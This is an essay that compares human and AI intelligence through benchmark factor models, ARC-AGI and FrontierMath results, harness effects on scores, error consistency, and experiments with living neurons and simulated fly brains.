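Another problem is that the steps between levels may not be equal. Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities they measure as lying on a ratio scale, which requires equal steps. Success half the time at level 4 has a clear meaning, but this does not show that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

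The ability scales also come from research on people and animals, which makes the profiles easy to understand. But if an AI system solves a problem by a method people don't use, the scales may describe what the problem would demand of a person rather than what it demanded of the system. The program's success on new tasks suggests that this isn't a serious limitation for most current text questions, though it might be for systems that work less like people than today's language models do.

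### Samples with only digital systems

Because every AI model in these studies ran on digital chips, their scores alone can't show whether brains have an ability that digital computers lack.

The first component's share of the variance depends on how much the test-takers differ, so Krakauer's 90 percent for AI models, against the 40 to 60 percent typical of people, does not show that machine intelligence is more uniform. Krakauer's sample runs from Llama 2, a fairly weak model from 2023, to much stronger reasoning models. Giving one exam to both ten-year-olds and university graduates would also produce a very large common factor. Epoch's figure of about half, from a wider range of benchmarks, is in the middle of the human range, but this is no better evidence that machine and human intelligence are equally uniform.

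A positive manifold also doesn't distinguish biological from digital systems. Krakauer cites evidence of one in mice, so it occurs in at least two species with brains as well as in language models. Finding one in each group doesn't show that the groups share a single dimension, since a ranking that works within each group may fail when the groups are mixed. Lewis expects the common factor to be much weaker if people take AI benchmarks or AI models take IQ tests. Checking this requires giving people and AI models the same tasks.

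## The same tasks given to people and to AI systems

In September 2026, researchers at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people and AI models into one statistical model. They started from the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and added nine groups of people, treating each group as another test-taker. The groups included average people, skilled generalists, experts in a field and committees of experts. One scale couldn't describe people and AI models together, so the researchers used four.

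### Why one axis fails

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each, so guessing earns about 25 percent. Experts in the relevant field score 81 percent, but highly skilled people from other fields score only 22 percent. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of colored squares. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and science and engineering graduates solve 98 percent of them. GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model from 2024, had the opposite pattern, answering about half of the GPQA questions correctly but solving about 5 percent of the puzzles.

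In Epoch's equation, a test-taker's expected score on every benchmark rises with capability, so whoever has the higher capability should do better on all of them. But skilled generalists score about 28 points below GPT-4o on GPQA and about 93 points above it on the puzzles. Measurement error might reverse a close result, but these gaps are large. When the researchers fit a single axis for people and models, they first removed eight benchmarks that people find easy.

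Their four-axis version gives each test-taker four abilities. In the usual notation for such models, the equation is

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

- θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's abilities.
- a₁ to a₄ are the benchmark's loadings, which say how much each ability counts.
- d is the benchmark's difficulty.
- g is the score that guessing would earn.
- σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's equation.

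Two abilities, one for puzzles and one for science, are enough to reproduce the reversal. Suppose a graduate has an ability of 2 in puzzles and −1 in science, and a model has −1 in puzzles and 2 in science. On a benchmark that depends only on puzzles, with a loading of 1, a difficulty of 0 and no chance of guessing correctly, the graduate scores 88 percent and the model 27 percent. On a similar science benchmark with four options per question, the graduate scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27 ≈ 45 percent and the model about 91 percent.

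The equation adds the abilities together, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all the abilities it tests at once, but the computation never converged on a solution.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1 and 2, and a test of where a falling ball will land | Probably above average people, but below experts |
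| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Questions in biology and chemistry, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as repairing software or doing freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests of reading and general knowledge | Unknown, since no current model has taken the main tests |

Every model since 2023 scores higher than every group of people on the science axis. The researchers think this lead mostly reflects how much the models can recall. Language models have read about every scientific field, whereas a chemist, for example, knows one.

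Researchers forecast that, if recent trends continue, the best models will match experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. They made these forecasts days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than earlier models on a new kind of puzzle.

#### How much the four axes explain

The researchers compared versions of the index by removing one score at a time and checking how much probability each version gave to it. On the logarithmic measure they used, four axes scored about 1,000 points higher than one, with an uncertainty of about 33, and three axes scored about 810 points higher than one. The evidence that one axis is too few is therefore much stronger than the evidence that there are exactly four. Some of the gain may come from differences among AI models, which one axis also describes imperfectly.

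The average test-taker has only about six scores, and only 6 percent of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled. With so many gaps, repeated runs of the program found two different sets of axes. The researchers got a single set only after adding two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The second is that each new model in a family probably improves on the one before it. These assumptions account for only about a tenth of the gain over a single axis. But the first builds a partial ranking of people into the index, so the index can't be used to test whether people fit that ranking.

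Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence but would soon pass every group on long tasks. Both placements fit the scores equally well. Better human data would help most, because the index's "average person" is a different set of volunteers on each benchmark.

On Lewis's question about mixing people and models, the index still clearly shows that a rough ranking works among recent language models but fails when people are added to the sample, as the profile view predicts.

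### Puzzles designed to be easy for people

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each task in this first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows two to five pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, colored blocks might float in the first grid and rest on the bottom edge in the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

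Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent, but typical people score lower. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) gave the public tasks to 1,729 people, who on average solved 76 percent of the training tasks and 64 percent of the harder evaluation tasks.

Machines improved slowly at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved 20 percent of the private tasks by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the record was still only about 34 percent in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. Late that year, a preview of o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 76 percent at about $200 a task and 88 percent at about $20,000 a task. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, *Claude Opus 5*).

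The first version of ARC-AGI had weaknesses that made it easier for computers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that most of its tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning. Chollet and the foundation he co-founded released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with larger grids and several rules that interact. In one of the new tasks, the test-taker must crop the grid to a frame, resize the colored shapes and fit each into a hole of the same shape.

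In tests for the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, 407 people worked on puzzles in a conference room and earned $5 for each correct answer on top of a fee. They solved about 66 percent of the puzzles they attempted, and each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people. None of the participants' reported traits, such as occupation or programming experience, clearly predicted how well they did. No AI system in the first table of results scored above 3 percent. In February 2026, less than a year after the benchmark's launch, Google reported a score of 77.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

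Some of this progress may come from practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. After millions of these, few new puzzles are unfamiliar to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a sign of such training in a test of Gemini 3. The model received the grids as numbers, without a key to the colors they stood for, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors that ARC-AGI uses.

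### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of 135 simple computer games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to discover how the game works, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

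The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and gave them 90 minutes to play a series of games, each for the first time. About ten people tried each game. The designers kept a game only if at least two players finished it. They also rejected levels that a program pressing keys at random could beat more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The score rewards solving a game in few moves. For each level that an AI completes,

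level score = (moves by the median successful person ÷ moves by the AI)².

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person earns 25 percent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 percent. Using fewer moves than the person earns only a small bonus. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, and level 3 three times as much. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21. An AI that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as a person, therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 21 ≈ 29 percent. If it takes twice as many moves on each of them, it scores about 7 percent.

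At launch, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. The foundation contrasted this with people, who can solve 100 percent of the games. A forum user, momom2, objected that the comparison was close to p-hacking, or choosing a measure because it gives the desired result. The designers discard games that people can't solve, compute the standard from people who succeeded, and then penalize AI heavily for any extra moves.

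The objection is right about the 100 percent figure. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists every attempt at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent). All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. So a group of ten people can reliably solve any of the games, but an individual usually fails.

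People were far ahead of the models in March 2026, and the penalty for extra moves can't explain the gap. Testers stop a model once it has used five times as many moves as the human standard, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)² = 4 percent. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent in total, so it completed at most 0.5 ÷ 4 = 12.5 percent of the levels, counted by weight.

#### Two ways of testing the same model

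Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two different harnesses, and it scored 62.7 percent with one and 99.9 percent with the other. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see and remember.

OpenAI had studied this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is only about 40 grids at one character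 per square.

OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarize it when the record grew too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the same games.

The foundation now reports results from both kinds of harness. Its standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses each company's own system for managing memory. Astra's score depended more on the memory system than on extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's memory system and its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7 percent with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

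In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. Many news reports exaggerated the improvement by comparing Sol's score with the 99.9 percent that Astra scored in a different harness.

The higher score is more informative for a comparison with people because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly. Some harnesses give a model an unfair advantage. A team at Duke University designed one after studying a few of the games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. By contrast, OpenAI's memory system is a general feature of its products and contains no advice about the games.

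With that system, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves even after AI learned to finish the games. Astra tracked each game in its own compact notation, recording details such as where an object was, which way it faced and the order of the next moves. But running Astra on the 55 private games in the test cost $18,817, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

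Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes memorization unlikely but doesn't rule out practice with the general format. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but doesn't claim it has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems outside a computer.

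### Mathematics designed to be hard for people

FrontierMath's problems range from undergraduate to research mathematics, and the hardest, in Tier 4, can take specialists weeks. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, gave a selection of the problems to about 40 outstanding students and subject experts, who worked in teams with internet access. Together, the teams solved 35 percent of the selected problems in four and a half hours.

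When Tier 4 of FrontierMath launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. A revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

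| Test | People | Early AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% of public evaluation tasks | 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 66% of attempted puzzles | 3% (May 2025) | 77.1% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 42% of attempts at public games finished | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) |
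| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | Most people could solve none | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

The human and AI figures use different scoring, so the table shows only roughly where people stand. It does show that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In March 2026, the best models could solve research problems too hard for almost everyone, but could hardly get past the opening levels of games that ordinary people finish in about eight minutes.

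### Jagged intelligence

A person who can prove theorems can be trusted to add up a shopping bill. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that AI breaks this pattern. Researchers call an AI system's profile jagged because the system may do excellent work on one problem and then fail at a similar one that people find no harder.

One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. A model that subtracts the five answers 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

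Mitchell also explains why a high score can be misleading. GPT-4 did far better on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 than on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems or their solutions. A program for recognizing skin cancer relied partly on whether a photo included a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside malignant growths. Bar exams and IQ tests have a related problem, because their designers assumed that nobody taking them had memorized much of the internet.

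These are problems with inferring a broad ability from a score, whether or not people and machines differ in kind. The examples also involve old models, so they don't show how uneven the best current models' abilities are. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, gives a more recent impression in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026. One task was to turn a small keyboard into a game console without published instructions, and the model did it at the first attempt. He calls the model "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He still finds that it falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but says that simple errors are no longer the cause and that the gaps have become harder to describe.

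### Whether people and models fail on the same items

Two test-takers can get the same score but miss different questions. If people and models solved problems the same way, the same questions should tend to be difficult for both. Researchers can check whether they are by comparing answers question by question.

Some agreement happens by chance. Suppose that a person and a program each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. Even if their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so they agree on 68 percent in this sense. Error consistency measures how far the observed agreement exceeds that level:

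κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the person and the program agree on 84 percent of the pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 0 means knowing which pictures the person got wrong doesn't help predict the program's mistakes, and a κ of 1 means both get exactly the same pictures wrong.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced this use of κ in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They found that image classifiers with different designs made very similar mistakes, but that agreement between classifiers and people was little better than chance. In a 2021 follow-up, they tested newer programs on distorted pictures. The best were nearly as accurate as people but still failed on different pictures. Programs trained on ten to a thousand times as many images often made mistakes more like people's. All the programs ran on digital chips, so at least part of the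 difference between their mistakes and people's came from training.

Language models also share mistakes with one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study compared models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would choose the same wrong answers.

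*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares how people and recent reasoning models solve ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles in which each group of tasks tests one idea, such as "inside" or "above". The researchers asked people and models for the finished grid and the rule behind it. When the puzzles came as text, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people did. But the models' rules relied more often than people's on accidental features of the examples, such as the numbers that stand for the colors, and less often on the idea the puzzle was meant to test.

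When the same puzzles came as pictures, the models got far fewer grids right, although they often still described the correct rule. Judging by accuracy alone therefore overstated how humanlike the models were on text and underestimated them on pictures. Stated rules are imperfect evidence, because the explanations people and models give don't always match how they reached an answer. But a model that described a coincidence in the numbers probably hadn't grasped "inside".

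These studies suggest that people and models often reach similar scores in different ways, but they don't show how much the difference matters. A shortcut that works on every puzzle in a test may fail on a new kind of puzzle, or it may be a real regularity that people overlook. Researchers could make a more detailed comparison with ARC-AGI-3 by checking whether models get stuck at the same points as people, because the foundation has published move-by-move records of all 342 human attempts at the public games.

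### Physical skill

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could already do well at checkers and on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move seemed almost impossible. This contrast is called Moravec's paradox, and Pearce uses it in his case for binding. Moravec's explanation was that evolution had much longer to develop perception and movement than reasoning. People find walking easy because most of the work happens without their noticing.

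Moravec left open the possibility that machines would eventually walk and see well. In an essay ten years later, he pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social skills among the peaks. Computing power rises through it like a flood. The picture combines the two main views of AI progress. A single quantity rises, as on the single-scale view, but machines become able to do tasks in an order that doesn't match how difficult people find them.

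Physical skill was still among the hardest things for AI in 2026, but AI systems had begun to manage it. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a general model that can also control robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a set of tasks for a simulated robot with two arms. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent, and the previous version of Fable scored 27.6 percent. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's statement that Fable also did better than most systems built specifically for robots. In a video, real robots controlled by the model unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. Anthropic says the model improved even on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for.

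PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 percent success rate. That is impressive for a robot, but it still means 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts, each of which a person or another machine has to correct.

None of these results includes people doing the same task under the same conditions, so they show rapid improvement but not the size of the remaining gap. A fair test would have people operate the two simulated arms through the same cameras. They might do worse than with their own hands, and the difference would show how much human dexterity depends on having a human body. Sorting parts and unscrewing caps are also much narrower tasks than finding one's way around an unfamiliar kitchen, which a child can do.

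### What a closing gap shows

Astra's results rule out a structural limit on AI systems' ability to learn the rules and aim of a small game without instructions. They also count against the broader suggestion, made in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper in spring 2026, that AI models' reasoning was tied to what they already knew while human reasoning was not. Within six months, a model was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the people who had succeeded at them. Its training may have included more relevant experience than anyone outside OpenAI knows, but even so, the limit was not inherent to AI models.

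The foundation has responded to each success by designing a new test. It calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target", and it is considering future tests of open-ended invention. This is consistent with the single-scale view, since teachers also need harder exams as their students improve. On the profile view, designers can keep finding tasks on which people do better because people and AI have different strengths, and each round of training removes only the weaknesses that the last test exposed.

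The existence of such tests doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because their designers look for tasks that people find easy and AI fails. Suppose AI fails at only one in every thousand tasks that people find easy. A designer who considers 100,000 easy tasks will find 100 failures, enough for a benchmark on which people do well and AI scores almost nothing. A designer could likewise make people look incapable by keeping only games that no person can solve and at least two of ten AI models can.

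A better test would use tasks chosen before anyone knew how AI would do on them. Researchers could draw 1,000 at random from records of what people do at work and at home, give them to people and to the best models each year, and count how many only the people can do. On the single-scale view, that number should fall steadily towards zero as models improve. If it levelled off, or fell only where companies had trained models for those tasks, the profile view would explain the result better. The speed at which developers beat each ARC-AGI test is not a substitute for this count, because developers put effort into a famous test that they never put into an ordinary task.

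## Experiments that change the physical medium

People and language models differ in physical medium, but also in architecture, training and bodies. These differences always occur together in the people and models tested, so no analysis of their scores can separate the effect of the medium from the effects of the others.

Suppose people answer 95 percent of questions about toppling objects correctly and a model trained on text answers 40 percent. Engineers then train the same kind of model through a robot's cameras and arms, and it scores 90 percent. Experience would account for 50 points of the 55-point gap between people and the text-trained model, leaving only 5 for the substrate and everything else. If the retrained model still scored 40 percent, the gap could be due to the substrate or the architecture.

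### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would change only the material a system is made of and keep its organization, learning rule, experience, body and practice time the same. Researchers can approximate this test by giving living neurons a task that machines perform, or by copying a brain's organization into a computer.

It isn't obvious what counts as organization, though. If an experimenter copies a brain's wiring and the copy fails, a functionalist can say that the brain's chemical signals were part of its organization too. If the experimenter copies every molecule, the experiment tests whether a computer can simulate physics, which is the question behind the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. A digital copy that succeeds is therefore more informative than one that fails, because success refutes the claim that the ability requires neurons, whereas failure shows only that the copy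 lacks something.

Nobody has run a clean test on anything like human intelligence. The nearest experiments involve very simple games, single neurons and insects.

### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system built largely by the Melbourne company Cortical Labs. A layer of neurons, grown from mouse embryos or human stem cells, sits on an electrode-covered chip and controls the paddle in a simplified version of the arcade game Pong.

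Eight electrodes signal the position of the ball to the culture. The choice of electrode represents the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, represents its distance. A computer measures activity in other parts of the culture and moves the paddle up or down depending on which part is more active. When the paddle hits the ball, the electrodes all give the same burst for a tenth of a second. When it misses, they give pulses at random places and times for four seconds.

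Kagan and colleagues could not reward cells in a dish with points or food, so they relied on the free energy principle, co-author Karl Friston's theory that self-organizing systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should change their activity to avoid misses, because misses bring unpredictable noise.

The team compared the first 5 minutes of play with the last 15. Rallies became longer with both mouse and human cells, but not in three control conditions: a chip with no cells, cells that received no information about the ball, and a paddle that a computer moved at random. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of cells had longer average rallies than all the controls. They still played poorly, and when Kagan and colleagues counted long rallies, meaning more than three hits in a row, the human cells beat only the random paddle. The human cells had also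 started out worse than the controls without cells, so part of their improvement was making up for a bad start.

A further experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual bursts and noise, some had a silent pause after a miss, and some played on without interruption after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved during a session. This is good evidence that the consequences of the paddle's movements mattered, since all three groups received information about the ball. But the cultures showed no significant improvement from one day to the next, so their gains don't seem to have accumulated.

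The study would favor a difference in kind only if the cells had learned something that no digital system could learn from the same signals. Learning Pong can't show that, because DeepMind's algorithms had mastered the game many years earlier, as Scientific American pointed out when the study appeared.

#### Learning, playing and sentience

The study's title caused more controversy than its data. Kagan and colleagues used "sentience" to mean that the cells were "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, whereas most people use the word to mean the capacity to feel. Under the paper's definition, a thermostat that learns a household's routine might count as sentient.

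*A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter by thirty researchers in the same journal, reported a widespread negative reaction among scientists. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) accepted that the cells changed their responses but called these simple circuit responses. The NESS (2022) denied that the cells were playing Pong. It said that predictable stimulation reinforced random firing that happened to go in the right direction, and that the game was only one of many ways to display the result.

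That description is close to what psychologists call learning by reinforcement, so the cells may still have learned, but they could have done so without any idea of a ball or a game. A small program can also learn Pong from numbers without any such idea, so neither "learning" nor "sentience" in the authors' sense separates the cells from digital machines.

The ethicists Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) took the stronger sense seriously. In *Playing Brains*, they argue that on the DishBrain team's own assumptions about the brain, the system risks creating artificial suffering. The experiment measured only neural firing and the movement of a paddle, so it can't show whether any suffering occurred.

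### Neurons against learning algorithms

Cortical Labs later compared the cells with three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a neural network by trial and error using rewards (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, 2025). A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers trained each algorithm for 70 rallies. They also tried three formats for giving the algorithms information about the game, in case one put them at a disadvantage.

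With this little practice, the cultures did better than the algorithms on various measures of play. Khajehnejad and colleagues conclude that the cells are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. They suggest that larger digital networks may not be enough to match biological learning, and that engineers may need to change the algorithms "or even the underlying substrate".

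The comparison can't distinguish between those two possibilities. Each culture had about a million cells, which had already formed connections and had built-in ways of changing them. The algorithms had different architectures and learning rules, and belong to a family known to need a lot of practice. A digital learner can also learn much faster than the cells if its designer builds in the right assumptions. For example, a program that chooses between only two strategies, moving towards the ball and moving away from it, needs only a few rallies to find out which works, and then plays almost perfectly. Comparing that program with the cells would be unfair, but it shows that the number of examples a learner needs depends heavily on what it starts with.

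A fairer opponent would be a digital simulation of the culture itself, with the same neurons, connections and rules of change, playing through the same eight inputs. If the simulation consistently learned more slowly than the living cells, and adding biological detail didn't close the gap, that would support the difference-in-kind view. Researchers can't build this simulation yet because they would need to know the connections in a living culture and how each one changes.

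#### From Pong to Doom

In 2026 Cortical Labs showed neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game set in a three-dimensional maze. The cells lived on the CL1, a computer the company sells to other laboratories. Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom* reports the company's cell count. PC Gamer's *A petri dish of human neurons has learned to play Doom* explains that when a demon appears on the left of the screen, electrodes stimulate cells on the left of the chip. Software then translates some patterns of firing into shots and others into steps.

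Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs compares the human brain cells playing *Doom* to a beginner who has never seen a computer, and says they die a lot in the game. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that they do better than a system that fires at random, and that the company claims they reached this level faster than silicon-based learning systems.

Random shooting is a weak baseline because the software between the game and the cells could account for some of the success. A better control would keep that software and replace the cells with artificial noise or a recording of a culture that had never played. If the system still played as well, the neurons would have contributed little. To judge the claim of faster learning, readers would also need details that a video leaves out, such as which digital systems the company tested and how much practice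 each had.

### A deep network in place of one neuron

Other researchers have started from the digital side, with a single cell. An artificial neuron responds only to the weighted sum of its inputs. A pyramidal neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, receives signals along its branches, and a signal's effect depends on where and when it arrives.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random signals into a detailed model of a rat's pyramidal neuron and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. A network needed five to eight layers to match the model well. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, which let nearby signals on a branch strengthen one another, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

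This result mainly shows that one biological neuron does more computation than one artificial neuron, although some people sometimes take it as evidence that neurons have powers that computers lack. Comparing brains and AI models by counting units therefore makes brains look too simple. How much more computation a biological neuron does is uncertain. The deep networks had millions of adjustable numbers, but in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same neuron model with fewer than ten thousand, by using a unit with slowly fading memories and a branching structure.

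The study could not have found a structural limit in any case, because its "neuron" was already a computer simulation, whose behavior a digital machine could certainly reproduce. A real test would use living neurons and give each one the same signals many times. Because neurons are noisy, each cell's responses would vary, and that variation limits how well any model could predict them. If every digital model, however detailed, fell well short of that limit, that would be serious evidence for a difference in kind. The experiment is difficult because a pyramidal neuron has thousands of inputs, and researchers can control only a fraction of them at once.

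### A fruit fly's brain in software

The fruit fly is the largest animal whose adult brain researchers have simulated from a connectome, a map of nearly all the brain's connections. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled more than 125,000 neurons joined by 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals.

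Every neuron in the simulation follows the same two equations, with time in milliseconds:

20 × dv/dt = g − (v + 52)

5 × dg/dt = −g.

- v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts. At rest it is −52.
- g is the input from other neurons. Whenever a connected neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 for each synapse between the two, upwards if that neuron excites others and downwards if it inhibits them. It then fades.
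- When v reaches −45, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to −52.

A neuron at rest has to gain 7 millivolts to fire. Because the input fades and the voltage leaks away, the voltage rises by at most about 16 percent of the jump in g. One incoming spike can therefore set off a resting neuron only if it arrives through roughly

7 ÷ (0.16 × 0.275) ≈ 160 synapses.

Weaker inputs have to add up. The researchers chose only one number themselves, 0.275. They took the wiring from the connectome and the other values from earlier research on flies. They did not train the simulation.

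#### How well it predicted real flies

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues switched on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, and in every run activity reached the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 run of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

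They then tested predictions on living flies, using light to turn particular neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions they could check, 91 percent were right. This figure slightly overstates the simulation's accuracy, because 106 of the predictions were about whether switching on one type of neuron would move the proboscis, and most types don't move it. The simulation got 101 of the 106 right, but answering "no" every time would have got about 92 right. Without those 106, its accuracy was 84 percent.

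Its positive predictions are more impressive. It predicted that 11 types of neuron would move the proboscis, and 10 did. It also predicted that a group of taste neurons, which researchers had linked to attraction, would make flies less willing to feed, and experiments confirmed this.

A very crude digital copy of the wiring got most of these reflexes right. A difference-in-kind view would have gained support if the simulation had failed broadly and kept failing as researchers added biological detail. The mistakes it did make also had plausible causes. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them has no effect, and the simulation's predictions were wrong for some neurons that work by inhibition. The simulation also leaves out neuropeptides, chemicals that spread beyond individual synapses, and its predictions were wrong for a type of neuron that seems to depend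 on them. Milinkovic and Aru could cite this as evidence that wiring alone isn't enough. But a programmer can add resting activity and chemical signals to a simulation, so these failures aren't yet evidence of something digital machines can't do.

The tests covered feeding and antennal grooming, which are mostly fixed reflexes. The simulation's connections never change, so it cannot learn, whereas real flies can learn to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock.

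### Bodies for simulated brains

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and fed. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was the one from 2024, whose lead author, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. Only the connection to a simulated body was new, and the company hadn't released it.

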